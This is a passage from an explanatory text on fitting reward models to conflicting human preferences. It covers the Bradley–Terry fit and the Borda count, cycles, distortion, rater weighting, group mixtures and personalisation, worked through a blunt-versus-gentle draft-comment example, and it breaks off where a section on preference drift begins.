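A house style is easy to check and works well where users have the same needs, such as in formatting dates. Where their needs differ, it favours the largest group over the others. The main advantage of guidelines over copying is that they can produce an answer no writer would have given unprompted, although in the example nobody gets their favourite reply. Guidelines are also expensive, as the four weeks of training for the Polish corpus's writers suggest, and whoever writes them decides what counts as a good compromise.

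Tagging does better than the alternatives if the tags are correct. A correct tag is worth 10 here and a wrong one 0, so tagging beats the mixed reply only if more than 80% of the tags are correct when the model is used. The tag should describe the situation rather than the writer, unless the two are correlated. If every demonstrator comments on both kinds of draft, knowing who wrote a comment doesn't help predict what a user needs, and tagging by name leaves the average value at 5.2.

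Keeping the mixture makes sense when variety is itself useful, as in simulating a population or suggesting names for a café. It can also work if users see several replies and choose between them. With three independent draws from the 60/40 mixture, at least one suits the user about 88% of the time. This gives an average value of 8.75, higher than the mixed reply's, before counting the effort of reading all three. But if fine-tuning has narrowed the model to blunt replies, showing three is no better than showing one.

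## Fitting one reward model to inconsistent comparisons

After supervised fine-tuning, a language model can still give blunt comments to some users and gentle ones to others. A reward model can't represent both preferences, because it gives each reply a single score. When raters disagree about two replies, training has to score one higher or score them equally, and the Bradley–Terry formula determines which.

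### Why the fit ranks replies by their wins

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores put replies in the order of their Borda count. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the count as a voting rule in the eighteenth century: a candidate gets a point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks lower. For chatbot replies, the count is the average chance of winning a comparison:

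Borda(a) = average of P(a over b) across the other replies b

Here P(a over b) is the share of choices that go to a when all the hidden contexts are pooled. Reply a gets a higher score than reply b exactly when a has the higher Borda count.

The theorem assumes that every pair of replies is equally likely to be compared, that the comparisons are unlimited, and that the model can score each reply independently of the others. The first assumption can be relaxed. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) let the developer draw both replies independently from any distribution, and the average then gives more weight to rivals that are drawn more often. The assumption about scoring matters more. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), a reward model that only adds up weighted features can't always reproduce the Borda ranking.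 Large neural networks are more flexible, but they also have to generalize from one prompt to another, so the theorem describes them only approximately.

The proof is short. Training adjusts each score until no small change improves the fit. The slope of the loss as the score of a changes is proportional to

Σ_b [predicted chance that a beats b − actual chance that a beats b]

At the best fit this sum is zero, so each reply's predicted wins add up to its actual wins, even if the model is wrong about every single pair. The predicted total for a reply with score t, counting a tie with itself, is

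Σ_b 1 / (1 + e^−(t − u(b)))

which rises whenever t rises. A reply with more wins must therefore have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of totals back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. Both assumed that a single set of scores had produced the comparisons. The proof doesn't need that assumption, which is why it also covers people who want different things.

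### The winner in the draft-comment example

Suppose the people who ask for comments also compare the replies, each with their own draft in mind. The table gives the chance that the reply in each row beats the one in each column.

| Reply | Against blunt | Against mixed | Against gentle | Sum | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Mixed | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | 1.0 | 8 |
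| Gentle | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.8 | 4 |

The blunt reply has the most wins and gets the highest score, although the mixed reply is worth more on average. The fitted scores are about 0.27 for the blunt reply, 0 for the mixed one and −0.27 for the gentle one. These scores imply that the blunt reply beats the mixed one 57% of the time and the gentle one 63% of the time. Both figures should be 60%, but their sum of 120% is correct.

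These gaps are small, but the next stage of training can magnify them. In the idealized version of this stage that Halpern and colleagues describe, the tuned model's probability of giving a reply is proportional to its original probability times e^(k × score), where k sets how strongly training favors high scores. A model that starts out giving the three replies equally often would give the blunt one 43% of the time at k = 1 and 93% at k = 10. After SFT on answers from the same people, it would give the blunt reply 60% of the time.

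Comparisons record which reply wins but not by how much. If the mixed reply were worth 1 to everyone instead of 8, the blunt reply really would be best, but people would make the same choices, so no algorithm could tell the two cases apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that when people always choose the reply they value more, no method that turns pooled comparisons into fixed scores can always rank replies by their average value.

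The Borda count replaces values with ranks. Within each situation, a reply gets credit for the share of the other replies it beats, and this credit is averaged over situations. The mixed reply comes second in both situations, so it gets half the possible credit whether it is a close second or a distant one. Likewise, with the Pell Grant, a poorer student's large loss counts no more than a richer student's mild preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that ignoring the strength of preferences has an advantage, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

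Ratings would supply the missing information if everyone used the scale the same way. A model trained to minimize squared error on the ratings learns each reply's average rating, so it would rank the mixed reply first.

The Borda winner can also differ from the majority's choice. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example of five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, but red has more wins in total, seven to blue's six, because nobody ranks red last. Some people would call red a fair compromise, but Halpern and colleagues describe the classic complaint that the Borda rule favours bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

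### How the pool of replies changes the winner

A reply's count depends on which other replies it is compared with. Suppose the developer adds two slightly worse gentle replies, which everyone ranks just below the original gentle reply in both situations. The original always beats both, so its count rises from 0.8 to 2.8. Blunt and mixed beat them only when the draft is for work, so blunt rises from 1.2 to 2.4 and mixed from 1.0 to 2.2. The original gentle reply now comes first, although it has the lowest average value of the original three.

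Everyone would still make the same choice between blunt and gentle, so the change comes entirely from the fitting. This differs from the decoy effect, in which an extra option changes how people choose between the original ones. Any of the three replies can win, depending on what else is in the pool. If the developer instead added one slightly worse version of the mixed reply, mixed would come first, with 2.0 against 1.8 for blunt and 1.2 for gentle.

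Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's replies to a prompt often cluster around a few answers, each in many wordings, and that the number of wordings reflects the sampling more than what people want. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard fit is sensitive to such near-duplicates. The effect depends on how raters treat them. If raters saw the two extra gentle replies as equal to the original and split evenly, gentle would rise only to 1.8, and blunt would stay first. But even exact copies can reorder the other replies in a pool, because any reply that does well against the copied one gets extra wins.

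Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to replies that resemble others. In the example, counting each of the three gentle replies as a third of a reply puts the blunt reply narrowly back in front. In their small test, which used answers to one prompt and language models as raters, near-duplicates changed the standard scores much more than the weighted ones. The method needs a good measure of similarity, and it can't show that the mixed reply is worth 8, because the comparisons don't contain that information.

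### When the ranking matches average value

The fit gets the order right under some common conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, apart from some unusual distributions, the scores rank replies by their average values if the hidden context raises or lowers each reply's value by a random amount, independently of the others and with the same spread for every reply. This result covers a rater who slightly misjudges every reply, but not the draft-comment example, where the purpose of the draft moves the values of blunt and gentle by 10 points in opposite directions and doesn't change the value of mixed.

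Misclicks are also harmless if they are equally common on every pair. If 20% of answers are reversed, the sums in the example become 1.12, 1.00 and 0.88, and the order stays the same. Wu's reward models likewise kept most of their accuracy after random label swaps. But errors that favour one kind of reply do cause harm. If tired raters tend to pick the longer reply, longer replies will score too high.

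Random error can even help. The example assumes that people with work drafts always choose blunt over mixed, although the two are worth 10 and 8. People may instead be less reliable when the values are close. If they follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with half a point of score for each point of value, they choose the better reply 73% of the time when the gap is 2, 98% when it is 8 and 99% when it is 10. The sums become 1.25 for mixed, 1.04 for blunt and 0.70 for gentle, so the mixed reply comes first. This happens because the error rate now depends on how strongly people feel. People with work drafts pick mixed over blunt fairly often, but hardly anyone picks a reply worth 0 over mixed.

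Comparisons give limited information about how strongly people prefer one reply to another. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies people who each have their own values for replies, between 0 and 1, and who choose the better reply more often when the gap in value is larger. It measures a method by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method delivers. If people choose a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, and each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5. In some cases, then, users get at most about 40% of the average value they could have had. The limit gets worse as people choose more reliably, because people who make fewer mistakes reveal less about the strength of their preferences.

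Standard RLHF can do much worse than this limit. Developers usually keep the tuned model close to the model they started from, and Gölz and colleagues found that under this restriction the distortion can grow exponentially as people become more reliable. The distortion has no upper bound for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare. Their analysis gives the same results for direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

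Even when people make no errors and a majority always prefers the reply with the higher average value, the fitted reward model can rank replies in the wrong order. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, reply a is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest. Reply b is worth 3 to 90% of people, including everyone who likes a, and 1 to the rest. Reply c is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in each pair a majority prefers the reply with the higher average. But b gets the highest score, because the shares of people who prefer it to a (0.4) and to c (0.9) add up to 1.3, while the shares who prefer a to b and to c (0.6 each) add up to 1.2.

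### Raters who gain by misreporting

A rule that counts wins gives people a reason to answer tactically. In the draft-comment example, the blunt reply ranks first but is worth nothing to people with personal writing. If they all claimed to prefer mixed to gentle, the sums would be 1.4 for mixed, 1.2 for blunt and 0.4 for gentle. They would then get the mixed reply, which is worth 8 to them instead of 0, and the average across all users would rise from 6 to 8.

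People with work drafts could respond by claiming to prefer gentle to mixed. That would lower mixed to 0.8 and put blunt back in first place. The data would then show 60% of people preferring gentle to mixed, when 60% really prefer mixed to gentle. A repeat check wouldn't detect this, because people can give the same tactical answer twice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voting theorists have long known this about the Borda count. The problem is probably small with hired raters, who may never use the chatbot and can't see how other people are answering. It could matter more when a company trains on feedback from its own users, or when raters act for a community (the role Coyne calls authority), because these people have a stake in the outcome and may be able to coordinate.

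### Cycles

Pooled choices can contradict each other even when every person is consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three replies in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

The Bradley–Terry formula can't reproduce such a cycle. It needs a score gap of about 0.69 to predict a 67% preference, so the gaps from A to B, B to C, and C back to A would have to add up to about 2.08. But the gaps around any loop add up to zero. The best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, just as it would if people had no preference.

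Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, cite a proof that with just three raters, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of replies grows. This is less serious than it sounds, because the number of possible trios of replies grows much faster than the number of replies, and a cycle among poor replies does no harm if everyone agrees on the best one.

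Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem by not using scores. It predicts the winner of each pair directly, then looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture beats more than half the time. For the cycle above, that mixture gives each reply a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues proved that this method's distortion essentially matches the best possible guarantee, even when the tuned model has to stay close to its starting point. But the method still depends on which reply wins, so with error-free choices in the draft-comment example, it always gives the blunt reply, which beats both others.

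A reward model scores a reply using only a representation, a list of numbers that summarizes the text, and the choice of representation affects which cycles the model encounters. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the model's avoidable error into two parts. One part arises because replies with the same representation must get the same score. The other comes from disagreements among the remaining replies that no set of scores can fit. A richer representation reduces the first part but can increase the second.

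In their example, three replies form a cycle like the one above. A representation with one feature can't distinguish A from C, so the model has to score them equally, although two thirds of people prefer C. Adding a second feature distinguishes all three replies, but no scores can fit the full cycle. Dong and colleagues also ran tests on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot replies. As the representation became richer, the error from indistinguishable items fell and the error from inconsistency rose. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of richness.

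This is weaker evidence for simple representations than it may seem. If a richer representation keeps all the old features, a model can ignore the new ones and reproduce the old scores, so its lowest possible total error can't be higher. In the three-reply example, both representations give the same scores, and only the explanation of the error changes. Where the total error rose in the tests, the likely cause is how the researchers fitted or limited the scores. The result is more useful for diagnosing where error comes from. As reward models get better at telling replies apart, more of their remaining error will come from disagreement that a single score can't express.

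### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a way to detect hidden context. Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each reply. In one version the range is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that a beats b is

P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In the other version, the model spreads its probability over ten evenly spaced scores. A wide range suggests that the reply's value depends on something missing from the input. Collecting more comparisons won't necessarily narrow it, because the range represents disagreement and not a shortage of data.

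They first tried this on artificial data in which a hidden coin toss affected the value of only some options. The ordinary fit followed the Borda count, as the theorem predicts, while the new method gave wide ranges to the affected options. They then used a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters had judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The table shows how much of the variation in scores the visible text explained, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

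| Training data | Bell-curve version | Ten-score version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The drop in the last row shows that the method detected the mixed criteria even though it was given no information about them. Ranking replies by the low end of their range also made the reward model less likely to favour unsafe replies, with little effect on its accuracy on ordinary requests.

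In the original data, raters judging harmlessness had mostly seen prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, so a model could guess the criterion from the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. The test is good evidence that the method can detect a strong conflict, but weaker evidence that it can detect subtler ones, such as those between raters who interpret "helpful" slightly differently.

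The predicted ranges may also be wrong. In the draft-comment example, the values of both the blunt reply and the gentle reply vary, but the bell-curve version can fit the error-free comparisons almost perfectly by giving a wide range to only one of them. The fit is equally good with either one. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the ranges are accurate. A developer can safely treat a wide range as a reason to look at a reply more closely, but not as a measurement of how much people disagree about it.

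Later researchers have used the theorem to treat choosing a training loss as choosing a voting rule. Procaccia and colleagues extended it to an exact equation between scores and win rates, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) matches other common losses to the voting rules they resemble. Other researchers build personalised reward models to infer the hidden context instead of summarising its effects.

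### Does it matter in practice?

Xiao and colleagues try to explain why chatbots trained with RLHF are popular and useful even though the method fails many tests from voting theory. They point out that developers usually pay for only one rater per comparison, so each pair in the data has a single winner rather than a percentage of raters favoring each reply. If one reply wins all its comparisons, it has the most wins and gets the highest score. If the recorded choices form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce it.

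The proof is correct, but the majority it refers to is the answer of a single person for each pair. If one randomly chosen person judges each of the three pairs in the draft-comment example, blunt wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time, even though most people prefer it to either alternative. Mixed wins both of its comparisons 24% of the time and gentle 16%, and in the remaining 24% the three answers form a cycle. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts will in effect pool these answers again, which probably brings back something close to the Borda count. Xiao and colleagues describe the good behaviour as largely a by-product of cost, and warn that it may not last if developers collect several answers per pair.

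For that case they recommend taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many rivals they beat. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems already do this. Under this rule, the two extra gentle replies would not change the ranking in the draft-comment example, since blunt would beat four rivals, mixed three and gentle two. But the rule still puts blunt above mixed, and it treats a 51% preference like a 99% one, so it discards even the hints about strength that people's mistakes provide.

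Oko, Ulichney and colleagues offer a stronger defence in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They show that the exponential losses Gölz and colleagues found arise when the compared replies come from a different distribution than the starting model's replies. When the two distributions match, a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee any method can offer. When they differ, the loss grows with the size of the mismatch. According to a plain-language summary of the paper, RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users differ.

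That conclusion is reasonable, but "within a constant factor of the best guarantee" still allows large losses, since the best guarantee itself allows a distortion of about 2.5 in the case above. The evidence is also mathematical and includes no measurements of how well a real chatbot serves people who want different things. Commercial success doesn't show this either, because on many prompts nearly everyone prefers the correct, clear reply, and the Borda count, the majority and the average value all give the same result. A chatbot could handle these prompts well and still give blunt comments to everyone who shares a poem.

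Developers can act on this result by collecting comparisons between replies from the model they are about to tune, instead of reusing a public dataset of replies from other models. This costs more, because raters have to compare new replies whenever the starting model changes.

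## Modelling people and situations separately

To give job applicants blunt comments and poets gentle ones, a model needs to know more about the situation or the person. Otherwise, the developer has to decide how to settle the disagreement. The main options are:

| Remedy | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Add the situation to the input | The situation, recorded in training and known or guessed in use | A wrong guess gives people the reply that suits them least |
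| Weight raters by reliability | An ID for each rater, and one right answer for each pair | It can treat a minority taste as error |
| Fit groups of raters | Several answers per rater, or choices among three or more replies | Different groupings can fit the same data |
| Fit each person | Many varied answers from that person | It can learn the person's slips |
| Keep the disagreement and apply a voting rule | The share of people who prefer each reply to each of the others | The minority may get nothing |

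### How much disagreement has a cause

Modelling people or situations separately is worth the effort only if disagreement is more than error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for causes of disagreement in two public datasets in which several people judged each pair of replies. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs and four raters for each, raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs and three to five raters for each, they disagreed in 24%. Both figures leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

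The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted them by likely cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Reply length contributed to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth of the disputes in each dataset, and errors in the replies contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. More than 75% of disputes involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than raters' mistakes.

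The evidence for lasting tastes is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts without asking the raters, and they agreed only moderately on how to classify them. The analysis also used no repeated judgements, so it cannot distinguish a rater who always prefers short replies from one who chose the shorter reply because they were in a hurry that day. The study does show that most disagreement has an understandable reason, which casts doubt on the usual practice of treating it as noise.

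Ordinary reward models don't identify which pairs of replies are divisive. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model rated a strongly disputed pair as more divisive than an undisputed one. Guessing would score 50%, and Bradley–Terry models scored between 44% and 49%. Models that predicted a range of scores for each reply reached 58% to 62%, and they picked the preferred reply about as accurately as the Bradley–Terry models did.

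### Knowing or guessing the situation

The 80% threshold for tags in supervised fine-tuning also applies to a system that guesses what a draft is for. The system's replies are worth, on average, 10 times its accuracy, so they beat the mixed reply, worth 8, only if it guesses right more than 80% of the time. At 70% accuracy, they are worth 7 on average, and users would be better off with the mixed reply.

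A system that is unsure whether a draft is for work can give the mixed reply instead of guessing. If p is the probability that the draft is for work, the blunt reply is worth 10p on average, the gentle one 10(1 − p) and the mixed one 8. The best policy is therefore to be blunt when p is above 0.8, gentle when it is below 0.2, and mixed in between. Suppose a system recognizes half the drafts with certainty and can't classify the rest, 60% of which are for work. If it treats all the rest as work, it is right 80% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) and averages 8 per draft. If it gives the rest the mixed reply, it averages 9. This policy works only if the system's confidence is accurate. A system that is 90% confident that drafts are for work but right only 70% of the time will give blunt replies worth 7 on average, when the mixed reply would be worth 8.

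Asking the user scores 10 points minus the trouble of answering, so it beats the mixed reply if that trouble is less than 2 points. But a developer who tests models with automated judges may not see this benefit. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model acting as judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to replies that covered several readings of an ambiguous prompt, and 6.94 to replies that asked which reading the user meant.

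The 80% threshold depends on how much each reply is worth. If the mixed reply were worth 6, the threshold would be 60%. Comparisons don't supply these values, even when they're labelled with each draft's purpose, so developers who record the situation also need some ratings to know when the system should fall back on the mixed reply.

The other options on the screen are part of the situation too, as the decoy experiments showed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, built a choice model that represents their influence explicitly. The score of option j in a set S is

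u(j, S) = v(j) + Σ_k v(j; k) + Σ_k,l v(j; k, l) + …

where k and l are other options in the set. The first term is the option's value on its own. The next adds the influence of each other option, which is positive if k is a decoy that makes j look good. The third adds the influence of pairs of options, such as two extremes that make j look like a compromise.

DeepHalo's score on a London travel survey, in which people chose between walking, cycling, public transport and driving, corresponds to giving their actual choices a probability of about 53%. The equivalent figure was 42% for the standard model, which evaluates each option without considering the others, and 51% for a flexible neural network that does the same, so most of the improvement came from flexibility. On data about shopping trips around San Francisco, a version of DeepHalo limited to the influence of one or two other options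 fitted almost exactly as well as the full model.

The researchers didn't test DeepHalo on chatbot replies. Ordinary preference data would not suit it, because each reply is compared with exactly one other, and DeepHalo needs data in which the same reply appears in different sets. Decoys also seem to have little effect on things people judge by experience, so this remedy is probably not worth the extra data for most text.

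### Weighting raters by reliability

REALM gives careless raters' labels less weight, and Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, do the same for comparisons. They estimate the chance w that each recorded choice is correct:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Here p is the model's current probability that the chosen reply is better, and η is the rater's reliability. Training counts the choice as a vote of weight w for the chosen reply and 1 − w for the other one. It then updates the rater's reliability towards the average w of their choices and repeats the cycle. If p is 10% and the rater's reliability is 0.9, w is 50%, so the choice counts equally for both replies. If the reliability is 0.6 instead, w is 14%, so the choice counts mainly as a vote for the reply the rater rejected.

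Cao and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, whose training data come from 227 raters. They scored the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges replies against those of a reference system. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model with 7 billion. The gains persisted with a different judge. But the method is sensitive to its settings. On another dataset, the Mistral model won 35.5% of the time when training began with a reliability of 0.9, and about 31% when it began at 0.99 or 0.55.

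These gains don't show that the raters with low weights were careless. The method assumes that each pair has one true preference, but Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, in many cases over style. An automated judge evaluates every reply by the same standard, so its results can't show whether the replies became worse for raters with unusual tastes.

In the draft-comment example, REALM could treat a minority's votes as guesses, but RE-PO can do worse and reverse them. Suppose 60 raters only write for work and 40 only write for pleasure. The first group ranks the replies blunt, mixed, gentle, and the second ranks them in the opposite order. RE-PO can fit these data perfectly by giving the first group a reliability of 1 and the second a reliability of 0. It then reverses every vote from the second group, so all 100 raters appear to want blunt comments.

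### What anonymous comparisons can't reveal

Fitting groups allows for more than one right answer, but the developer first has to find the groups. If the data contain only two-way choices by anonymous raters, very different populations can look the same:

| Population | Each two-way choice | Choice of the best of three |
|---|---|---|
| Half rank blunt, mixed, gentle; half rank gentle, mixed, blunt | 50/50 | Blunt 50%, gentle 50% |
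| Half rank mixed, blunt, gentle; half rank gentle, blunt, mixed | 50/50 | Mixed 50%, gentle 50% |
| Everyone picks at random | 50/50 | A third each |

Anonymous two-way choices can't distinguish these populations, however many are collected, but a single round of three-way choices can. Someone who picks blunt from all three options prefers it to both mixed and gentle, so the answer links two comparisons made by the same person. A developer can also link two-way comparisons by recording who gave each answer and collecting several from each rater.

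In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) assume that each person scores a reply by adding up features such as relevance and style, with personal weights. If half the population has exactly the opposite weights to the other half, every pair of replies splits the population evenly, whatever those weights are. They then use a theorem from econometrics to show that one choice among three replies from each person is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires an unlimited number of people, sufficiently varied replies, and no connection between people's tastes and the replies they see.

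Three options are not always enough without those assumptions. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four replies. In one population, half the people rank them ABCD and half BADC. In another, half rank them ABDC and half BACD. Every ranking of two or three of the replies is equally common in both populations, so only rankings of all four can distinguish them. More generally, k groups can be impossible to identify from rankings of 2k − 1 replies or fewer, so three groups may require rankings of six. This is compatible with the result from Chidambaram and colleagues, who use shared features to combine evidence from many different sets of replies. The four-reply example has no shared features.

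Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that two Bradley–Terry groups can be recovered from two-way choices, except in special cases that make up a negligible share of the possibilities. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes this generic identifiability from the strict kind, which allows no exceptions. One exception is two groups of equal size with opposite tastes. Groups that are nearly opposite can be recovered in principle, but this would probably take a huge amount of data. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, models fitted to two-way choices did no better than guessing when there were three or four groups.

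### Results for groups and individuals

Chidambaram and colleagues also developed a method for fitting groups. It estimates the chance that each rater belongs to each group, trains a separate language model for each group on answers weighted by those chances, and repeats. They tested it on simulated users with three personalities, the first two exact opposites, and gave each user only one choice to make. The table shows how often the best model for each personality predicted its preferences:

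| Training | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Groups, two-way choices | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Groups, three-way choices | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Groups known in advance | 76% | 77% | 71% |

The third option helped with the opposite personalities, but accuracy stayed far below what the researchers achieved when they knew each user's group. In a second test, they simulated users from opinion polls in four countries, with 32 questions per user. Accuracy there averaged about 73% with or without fitting groups.

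A developer who has found the groups may still not know which one a new user belongs to. For this case, Chidambaram and colleagues train one model to minimize the largest regret, which is the gap between what a group gets and the best it could have had. In the draft-comment example, the blunt reply leaves people with personal writing 10 points short of their best, and the gentle reply leaves people with work drafts 10 points short. The mixed reply leaves each group only 2 points short, so it has the lowest maximum regret. On the opinion polls, the method reduced the largest regret from 3.18 to 1.73.

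Li and colleagues lengthen short rankings by adding replies from a base model, which they assume raters would place last. On average, their method sorted rankings into groups 43.7% more accurately than simpler methods and predicted rankings 15.2% more accurately. In one of the two main datasets, however, the groups are criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, which differ from each other more clearly than most people do. The added replies also provide no new human judgements.

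Fitting each person separately takes much more data per person. In the model with personal weights, the developer needs at least as many varied comparisons as there are features, and must know how often the person would make each choice, which a single answer doesn't show. Chidambaram and colleagues expect realistic reward models to have too many features for this to be practical. But according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), even minimal information about raters improves training, although reliably learning the best single policy takes full feedback from every type of user.

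Evidence from real people is scarce. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work on personalised reward models relied on simulated disagreement, whose features and frequencies the researchers chose. This can make users easier to model, for example when a simulated user always prefers short replies.

### Settling disagreement by vote

A developer who doesn't know which people hold which preferences can still choose how to settle disagreements between them. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proposes a voting rule that assigns probabilities to replies instead of picking a single winner. The result, called a maximal lottery, is a mixture of replies that no other mixture beats, which is also what Nash learning from human feedback is designed to find.

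The researchers tested the rule on a small language model with 2,048 artificial comparisons, using the earlier example in which three out of five people prefer blue to red. With only red and blue as options, both standard RLHF and the maximal lottery learned to answer blue. When the researchers added green, standard RLHF switched to red almost every time, while the lottery stayed with blue. When the preferences formed a cycle, the lottery gave each colour about a third of the time, and standard RLHF settled on one arbitrarily.

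The lottery divides its answers only when no option beats all the others, so it doesn't help the people who share poems in the draft-comment example. The rule keeps the choice of options from changing the result, and is most useful when the developer wants the majority's answer.

### When a personal model fits error

The main objection to personalising is that people's answers may be too unstable. If someone's choices are mostly error, a model trained on them will learn the error. A person who chooses at random between two styles five times has a 37.5% chance of picking the same style at least four times, and a personal model could be fitted to that pattern as if it were a real preference. With 20 answers, the chance of a split at least that lopsided falls to about 1%.

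*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows how to measure the lasting part of disagreement. The developer needs to know how often two people disagree about a pair, and how often one person contradicts their own earlier answer. The gap between these rates comes entirely from lasting differences between people. Dividing this gap by the first rate gives the lasting share of the variation, which is also the test–retest correlation for that pair.

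Suppose 70% of answers favour reply a, so two people disagree 42% of the time. The table compares raters who rarely change their answers with raters whose correlation is 0.25, the figure for choices in risk tasks:

| | Stable raters | Unstable raters |
|---|---|---|
| One person disagrees with their earlier answer | 12% | 31.5% |
| Lasting share of the variation | 71% | 25% |
| Accuracy of always predicting a | 70% | 70% |
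| Accuracy of repeating the person's last answer | 88% | 68.5% |

For the unstable raters, a system that relies on one earlier answer does slightly worse than one that ignores it. The objection is right about models trained on very little data, but it doesn't rule out personal models, because several answers can reveal a preference that one answer can't. If every unstable rater has a fixed view and makes mistakes at the same rate, someone who has chosen b once has a 46% chance of really preferring it, which rises to 78% after a second b. A good personal model should start from the group's preferences and move away from them only as evidence builds up.

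Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule based on their measurements. If many raters say they can't choose, the system should ask for more information or abstain. Otherwise, it should personalise when lasting disagreement is high and treat disagreement as noise when it is low. They tested the rule only on artificial data, and it can fail when the data doesn't record the situation. Suppose everyone in the draft-comment example writes both for work and for pleasure. Two people choosing between blunt and gentle comments will disagree 48% of the time, and one person's choices on two random occasions will differ just as often. The gap between these rates is zero, so the system would treat the disagreement as noise, even though everyone knows what they want for each draft.

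Repeating the question weeks later, with the purpose of the draft stated, would separate these cases:

| Pattern in the repeated answers | What to model |
|---|---|
| People repeat their own answers but disagree with each other | The group or the person |
| People change their answers when the purpose changes, and repeat them when it doesn't | The situation |
| People change their answers within minutes, with the same purpose | Error, or nothing if they have no view |
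| People repeat their answers within a session but not weeks later | The recent past, with regular updates |

Even if a person answers one question consistently, a personal model is useful only if it predicts their later answers to new prompts better than both a shared model and a model trained on somebody else's answers. The second comparison matters because extra examples might improve predictions no matter whose they are. In Asano and colleagues' tests, a person's own behaviour in another task predicted their choices only slightly better than a stranger's behaviour did. An advantage that small might not justify collecting and storing each user's choices.

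## Preferences that change after training or because of the system

A model trained on last year's comparisons learns last year's preferences. If people have since changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the model, a developer can retrain it on new data. Changes that the model causes are harder to deal with, because the new data partly reflect its influence.

### Giving older comparisons less weight

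Preference drift is a change in preferences after data collection. It can come from news, fashion or a new pool of raters. Some people in the kidney study seem to have changed how they decided within a few sessions. Standard preference learning treats a three-year-old comparison the same as one made yesterday.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that needs no separate reward model. In DPO, the score of reply a to prompt x is

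τ log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x))

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from and τ is a constant. A reply therefore scores well if training has made it more likely. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into a loss for each comparison, as usual. Non-stationary DPO then multiplies that loss by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present time step, t is the step when the rater made the comparison, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a comparison from the latest step counts in full, one from 14 steps earlier counts about half, and one from 99 steps earlier counts less than 1%. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

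Suppose raters compare blunt and gentle comments on the same draft, ten times a month for 100 months. For the first 80 months, 70% of them prefer the blunt comments, and for the last 20, only 30% do. The table shows what a model would estimate at the end.

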